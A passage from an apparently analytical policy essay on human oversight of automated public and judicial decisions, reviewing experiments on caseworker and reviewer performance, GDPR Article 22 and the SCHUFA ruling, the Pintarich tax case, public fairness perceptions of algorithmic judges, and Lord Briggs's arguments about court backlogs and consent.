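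If programmes go to the people who need them most, those left to search alone should be the ones who find jobs easily. Under the caseworkers' choices, this group's employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm's. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, and departures from its advice also reduced employment overall. The caseworkers may have had other aims. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and the caseworkers offset this by sending more natives to programmes. But employment fell among natives and did not change among immigrants.

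In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people would resist discriminatory advice from an AI system. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some got advice from an AI system that used gender and nationality, some from one that ignored both, and some decided alone. The researchers told the first group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

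The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Without AI they had slightly favoured women, but with the discriminatory system they favoured men. They also ignored a lot of good advice, choosing the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time even when the gap was large. As a result, they earned no more than the professionals who decided alone, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The task was artificial, with 12 quick choices and little information about each applicant, so reviewers with a full file might do better.

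Experts can also defer to a machine when they shouldn't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

Reviewers may also believe a prediction but use it for the wrong purpose. In 2013 and 2014, the Swiss canton of Fribourg showed caseworkers predictions of how long jobseekers would be unemployed, for a randomly chosen half of cases. It wanted caseworkers to help those at risk of long unemployment. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) found that they instead put more effort into people with short predicted spells, for example by meeting them again sooner. Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers feared blame if an apparently easy case went badly. This fits the data, but the experiment did not test it directly.

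The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection in an American county, where teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child going into foster care. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) found that children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it freed them to think about things it did not cover, such as a recent change in the family.

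Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this, because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical. The trial shows that the score helped the social workers, but the evidence that they did better than the algorithm alone is weaker.

Software can also help people check routine claims. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether creditors' requests for default judgments met a list of requirements. An AI assistant that cited the documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by over 25%. With its help, they made 48% fewer errors about the debtor's address and 47% fewer about the last payment and the time limit for suing. Addresses and expired debts had also caused problems in Europe's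 payment order procedures.

### Green's critique and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He argued that the policies also worsen the problem by making flawed algorithms seem safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

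*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a seminar of researchers from several fields, says effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The child protection teams seem to have satisfied these conditions, since they had information that the algorithm lacked and full power to decide. But the Swedish caseworkers also met the jobseekers and could depart from the recommendation, and most still did worse than the algorithm. So the conditions are probably necessary but not sufficient.

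*Better together* (2025) argues instead that involving people is a moral and political choice, which a society might keep even if machines could do the oversight. This does not answer Green's point about accuracy. People who want a human to consider their case may also expect that person to catch the machine's mistakes, and they could be wrong.

An overseer may also lack the power the policy assumes. EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that just adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful results, and it lists the belief that operators have the authority to decide as a wrong assumption. In Australian aged care, for instance, the officials who sign the decisions cannot change the funding class.

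Software can stop officials from using a power that the law still gives them. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a risk assessment tool used by US immigration officers. The agency removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Talbert adds that if a system leaves no room for a line of reasoning, that reasoning will not appear in the record, so a court reviewing the decision may never learn that the official could not use it.

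The EU's AI Act will require companies that supply high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on suppliers neglects causes of this bias such as the system's design and the setting where people use it. A warning could also worsen the decisions of people like Gaudeul's professionals, who already rejected too much good advice.

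An agency could meet Green's demand for evidence with a simple test. It could put some files with known errors among a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many the reviewer catches. It would also need to include files with correct decisions, to see how many the reviewer wrongly changes.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions. It allows them if a law authorises them, as Finland's does, if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision is necessary for a contract. In the last two cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law sets the safeguards, so the rights of benefit claimants depend largely on national legislation.

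The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an organisation can claim that a decision is not automated if an employee had some part in it. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it calculated the score, and argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

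The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score.

The case was about a private contract, but the same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency whose officials nearly always follow a fraud score. The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. An agency could measure reliance by showing officials the same files with high and low scores and counting how often their decisions change. An official who always follows the score would change the decision every time.

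Britain loosened its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations no longer need one of the three grounds in Article 22 for most automated decisions, but they must tell people about a decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which would include many decisions on disability benefits. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so a token signature should not be enough to avoid the safeguards.

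These rights mostly help people who know something is wrong and are prepared to object. In the example with 2,000 errors, a right to a human reviewer could raise the success rate above 80%, but it would do little for people who recognise an error and don't object. Explaining the right in the decision letter and enclosing a short form might help them more.

In Finland, an agency must tell people when it has decided their case automatically, according to Job Market Finland. They can ask the agency for an administrative review of an automated refusal instead of going straight to court.

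Since January 2024, Finnish Customs has also let software handle some requests for review, but only to grant what the customer asked for. An official must issue any other decision. A benefits agency could do the same for simple mistakes, for example by having software restore a payment when an employer corrects the wage it reported.

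## When the law and the public accept an automated decision

If software restores a claimant's payment, she needs to know the agency can't later say that nobody decided to restore it. Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, lost a court case on much the same point.

### A letter without a decision

In November 2014, Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Pintarich then discussed a lump sum with an official, Ian Celantano, who typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. According to the resulting letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and this "payout figure" included interest.

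Pintarich used the letter to borrow money from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter by mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest. Celantano had not read the letter before it went out. He had meant to agree to payment of the tax while the office considered the interest, which he wrongly thought was too large for him to cancel. Accountants Daily reports that the system did not let him change the letter's wording or its interest calculation.

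In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole account. Pintarich still lost by two votes to one, because the majority found that nobody had reached a conclusion to cancel the interest. They held that a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the letter was only the outward expression.

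Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official was following the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. He wrote that the usual idea of a decision, which starts with a human conclusion, may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, gets back with errors and signs without checking.

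The judges were in effect disagreeing about who should bear the cost of such an error. The office could have checked the letter, whereas Pintarich had no reason to suspect an error. But if every faulty letter bound the office, one mistake in a template could wipe out thousands of debts. Kerr's approach allows for this, because an agency may sometimes treat a decision as invalid and make it again if the official made a serious legal error. The tax office chose not to argue that. Pintarich's lawyers argued too late that the letter was a binding contract, so the court did not rule on that either. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to the Tax Institute (2018), which finds the debate over what counts as a decision of little practical help in running a modern tax system.

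The case does not establish that fully automated decisions are void, because the software had only filled in a template and had not decided anything about the interest. The majority called the situation unusual and accepted that their description of a decision might not fit every legal question. But in an automated case, either side could use their reasoning against the other. A claimant could argue that an automated refusal has no effect because nobody refused her. If she instead asked a court to review the refusal under Australia's main judicial review statute, which covers "decisions", the agency could reply that there was nothing to review. *Deliberation and automation*, an article about the case, argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision".

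### Handing over a statutory power

Parliament gave the Commissioner of Taxation the power to cancel interest. One person could not handle every request, so the Commissioner delegated the power to a Deputy Commissioner, and Celantano had authority to use it in the Deputy's name. At each stage, the power went to a person who could consider whether cancelling the interest was "fair and reasonable", one of the grounds in the statute.

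Software is not a person to whom an official can delegate in this way, so an agency is legally much safer letting software decide if a statute allows it. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decisions as the agency's own. Sweden's general permission for automated decisions took effect just over a month after the judgment, and Finland's more detailed statute followed in 2023.

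Laws like these resolve the objection that nobody made the decision, but people may still object that nobody considered what the law requires. Suppose a program cancels interest whenever the debt is below A$500 and refuses otherwise. A statute could make each refusal the Commissioner's decision, but a taxpayer who had been in hospital could still object that the program did not assess whether cancellation was fair. Revenue NSW had a similar problem when its software issued garnishee orders without taking the alternatives into account. The legislature could remove this objection only by replacing the discretion with a fixed rule, as Australia did with home care budgets, or by having an official consider the discretionary part of each case.

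A law like section 66 might not have helped Pintarich, because the program had no instructions for deciding whether to cancel interest. He needed a law that protects people who rely on an agency's letters, whether a person or a computer wrote them.

### Experiments on acceptance

Pintarich did not object to a computer-generated letter that cut his bill. Researchers have mostly tested how people react to automated decisions that go against them.

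In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man who lost a case and rate the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Depending on the version, the man wanted a refund for a US$2,500 camera with a smudged lens, bail on a drugs charge, or a shorter sentence for manslaughter. They also varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he got a hearing, and whether people could follow how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

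| Average fairness rating | Human | Algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

On average, people rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than a human judge. In a second experiment with 5,086 people, on the bail case alone, the difference was 0.58. A hearing raised the rating by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30, and neither effect clearly differed between human and algorithm. Together the two effects were about as large as the gap, so an algorithm that offered both was rated about as highly as a human judge who offered neither.

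This comparison favours the algorithm, since a human judge who held a hearing and gave a clear decision would still be seen as fairer. It is relevant where courts can't afford to give everyone a hearing but software could. In the experiment's hearing, the man only spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and people still thought this made the procedure fairer.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the gap, and beliefs about how thoroughly the decision-maker had considered the facts explained 27%. Only 12% came from whether the decision-maker understood the man's perspective, and 2% from whether he felt able to put his case. If these estimates are right, better evidence of accuracy might persuade people more than a friendlier manner. But they depend on strong assumptions. Someone who already dislikes algorithms may rate one as both unfair and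 inaccurate because of that dislike, without either belief causing the other.

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested how written reasons affected 4,250 people in Germany. Each person read about refusals in three cases, which concerned an asylum seeker's transfer to another city, a nursery place and a master's degree. Either an official had signed the refusal letter or the letter said that the decision was fully automated.

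Some of the letters gave reasons specific to the applicant. One told the mother that the nurseries she had chosen were full, while another told her that she could have got a place by considering nurseries further away. With reasons like these, the gap between human and automated decisions was about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, compared with at least 0.47 without them. Telling the mother that the nurseries were full worked better than telling her what she could have done differently, but across all three cases the two kinds of explanation did about equally well.

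Ratings also rose, by 0.30 points for automated decisions and 0.39 for human ones, when the letter merely said the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". That sentence gives the mother no way to check the decision. An agency could therefore make its letters more acceptable without making its mistakes easier to find. Language models increase this risk because they can write a specific, plausible reason for every applicant, even if it does not match how the system reached its decision.

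### The effect of adding a person

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the 2026 experiments, tested whether people accept software more readily if a judge reviews its recommendation. The 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Overall, giving a judge the final say closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions, even when the judge's review was minimal. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 264 people, who rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like decisions by a human alone.

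People who judge a procedure by whether a person took part can't easily tell a careful review from a quick signature. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing". Revenue NSW staff approved whole batches of orders based on green lights, which might have satisfied the participants but did not satisfy the Ombudsman. Reviewers also miss errors and sometimes change correct decisions to wrong ones, so a review that makes people more confident may not make decisions more accurate.

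A judge's involvement closed the perceived fairness gap between human and AI decisions completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. In a seminar on the same research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Hermstrüwer (2026) reported that Black participants considered the combined procedure less fair than White participants did. One possible explanation is that a judge's involvement reassures mainly people who trust judges.

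### Exact law, high stakes and winning

If the codifiability claim is right, people should accept software more readily when the law is exact. *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions* (Nagtegaal, 2021) reports a similar pattern among 109 Dutch and 126 British public employees, who thought an algorithm made the procedure fairer for simple decisions but preferred to have a manager involved in complex ones. Université Laval's summary of the study, *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, gives setting a daily expense allowance as an example of a simple decision and reviewing an employee's performance as an example of a complex one.

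The two tasks differ in more than complexity. A performance review can affect someone's career, and it may depend on qualities such as compassion that are hard to put into numbers. The employees were also judging their own managers' decisions, and may have suspected those managers of favouritism over expense claims. Someone applying for a benefit might feel differently about an official they don't know.

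The American results suggest the opposite. The camera refund had the lowest stakes and depended on two factual questions, while sentencing required moral judgement. Yet the algorithm's disadvantage did not differ significantly between the cases. People even rated an algorithm that imposed a prison sentence as fairer, on average, than a human who refused the refund. They may have sympathised more with the customer than with the bank robber, and this affected the ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided.

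However, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of exact law or high stakes. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.20 points wider for sentencing than for the refund, but allowing for chance, the true difference could be from about 0.25 points narrower to 0.65 points wider. An effect at the upper end of that range would be larger than the average gap.

Researchers could separate the two causes by using the same dispute throughout and changing only the amount and the legal rule. The landlord would claim either 60 or 6,000 euros for the scratched floor, and the law would either set a fixed price per scratch or base liability on whether the tenant took reasonable care. Researchers should also vary who wins. Every decision in the first American study and the German one was a refusal or a loss, so the results can't show whether people who win care how the decision was made. The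 participants also had no money of their own at stake.

The evidence is therefore strongest that a hearing, reasons specific to the case and a person's involvement affect whether an automated decision is accepted. It is mixed on whether acceptance also depends on how easily the decision can be reduced to rules, and too weak to show whether it depends on the stakes.

### Lord Briggs's democratic question

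In *AI and Civil Justice*, a speech at Oxford in May, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Briggs (2026) treated stakes as central. He argued that whether AI should replace judges is a "democratic question", because the public uses the courts and taxpayers pay for them. In his view, judges may offer their opinions but should not make the choice themselves.

He guessed that the average taxpayer may be happy for a robot to decide a quarrel over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but that people would want a human if they could lose their liberty, their home or access to their children, or face financial ruin. He based this on discussions during his review of the civil courts ten years earlier. He expects the line between these cases to be hard to define and to move over time.

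This line can contradict the codifiability claim. The kettle dispute might depend on a standard, such as whether the kettle was in reasonable condition for its age, while an eviction might depend on a rule, such as whether the tenant owes two months' rent. Briggs would probably let software decide the kettle dispute and keep a judge for the eviction. One reason to keep a judge is that judges can show mercy, which is most valuable to the tenant when the rule is clear and she has broken it.

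At a London conference, the High Court judge Joanna Smith said there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making and suggested straightforward traffic or parking disputes (Janes, 2026, *Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases*). These examples fit either approach. Parking cases usually involve small sums and fairly exact rules, though some would still need a gate, such as when a driver says that a tree hid the sign.

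Asking taxpayers whether they accept automated decisions is also problematic, because the decisions do not always bind them. Most voters will never claim unemployment benefit, and they might accept a cheap, harsh procedure for those who do. Public approval can give a legislature good reason to authorise automation, but it does not show that claimants accept the results.

Briggs also doubted that a judge's signature would be enough. He asked whether litigants would really be getting the human judge they expected if AI planned the decision and drafted the judgment, and the judge only approved them. He wants courts to be completely open about how far they use AI. Brazil is less strict and lets judges choose whether to mention AI in a written decision, although the court's internal system must record its use. Litigants there may therefore not be told about the AI, and people can't meaningfully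 accept a procedure they haven't been told about.

### The cost of waiting for a judge

The case for automated judges is strongest where people can't get a human decision at all. In his 2016 review, Briggs found that the main weakness of the English civil courts was poor access for small and moderate claims. Lawyers cost too much relative to the sums at stake, and the loser might also have to pay the other side's costs. A right to a human judge doesn't help a tenant who can't afford to sue for the 600-euro deposit they are owed.

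AI may make the delays worse. Free chatbots can now turn someone's account of a grievance into a passable legal claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer to read and answer it. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of claims from people without lawyers.

Suppose a court receives and decides 1,000 claims a month, and chatbots raise the number of new claims by half. The backlog grows by 500 a month, so after two years it contains 12,000 claims, which is a year's work for the court. New claimants then wait a year longer, and the wait keeps growing. The court could keep up if its judges became 50% more productive, but Briggs thinks tools for summarising files and doing research would fall well short of what is needed.

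He sees few alternatives. Ten years ago the English civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, but it disappeared in the pandemic. Taxpayers seem unlikely to fund many more judges, especially while the criminal courts also have a severe backlog. He also rejects raising court fees to keep claims down. He believes human judges are mainly irreplaceable, but he gives his opponents a serious argument, because refusing both robot judges and higher taxes means choosing long delays.

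People make the decisions at British Columbia's online tribunal, but delay still affects satisfaction. In its survey, far more respondents were satisfied with the tribunal's fairness than with its speed. The American and German experiments left out delay, comparing a human with an algorithm as if both were equally available. A more realistic experiment would offer a choice between a decision by software next week and one by a judge in two years, then vary the wait to find out when people change their minds.

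A quick automated decision is worth little if it is wrong, because the loser may appeal and join the queue for a judge anyway. A cheap automated decision could still help if most people on both sides accept it and those who don't can reach a judge quickly.

### Consent

People might decide for themselves whether an AI can rule on their case. Private arbitration already rests on consent, and the American Arbitration Association uses its AI arbitrator only if both sides opt in. Their agreement gives the arbitrator its authority, so no statute has to grant it.

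Opting in works less well for reducing court delays, because one side often benefits from them. A landlord who has unfairly kept a deposit has little reason to agree to a decision next week if refusing means keeping the money for two more years. People who opt in may also have simpler disputes or trust technology more, so their satisfaction would not show how others would react.

Consent is sometimes mostly a formality. In the camera case, the customer agreed to arbitration by buying the camera, because the seller's terms required it for all disputes. He could have bought one elsewhere, but few shoppers compare arbitration clauses. That case received the lowest fairness ratings of the three, although it differed from the others in too many ways to attribute the low ratings to the clause.

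A court could instead send small claims to software unless someone asks for a judge. This opt-out would cover many more cases, but silence is poor evidence that someone consents, just as a debtor's silence is poor evidence that they owe the money. Some people would not read the notice. Others would want a judge but accept the software because the judge cost more or took two years. People have a fairly free choice only if asking for a judge is easy and carries no penalty, which requires the court to keep enough judges for those who ask.

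Benefit claimants usually have no choice about who handles their claim. Only the state can pay a mother her child benefit, so ticking a box to consent to automation would mean little if she lost the money by leaving it blank. The authority to automate the decision has to come from legislation, and any acceptance on her part depends on how the agency treats her.

A claimant's view is also hard to infer from surveys of the general public. Henning and Langenbach found that parents rated the refusal of a nursery place 0.15 points lower than people without children did, but people with more experience of nursery applications rated it higher. Closeness to the problem could therefore raise or lower ratings. An agency could learn more by offering a random sample of claimants a free and equally quick switch to an official, then counting how many accept, including among those whose claims the software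 has refused.
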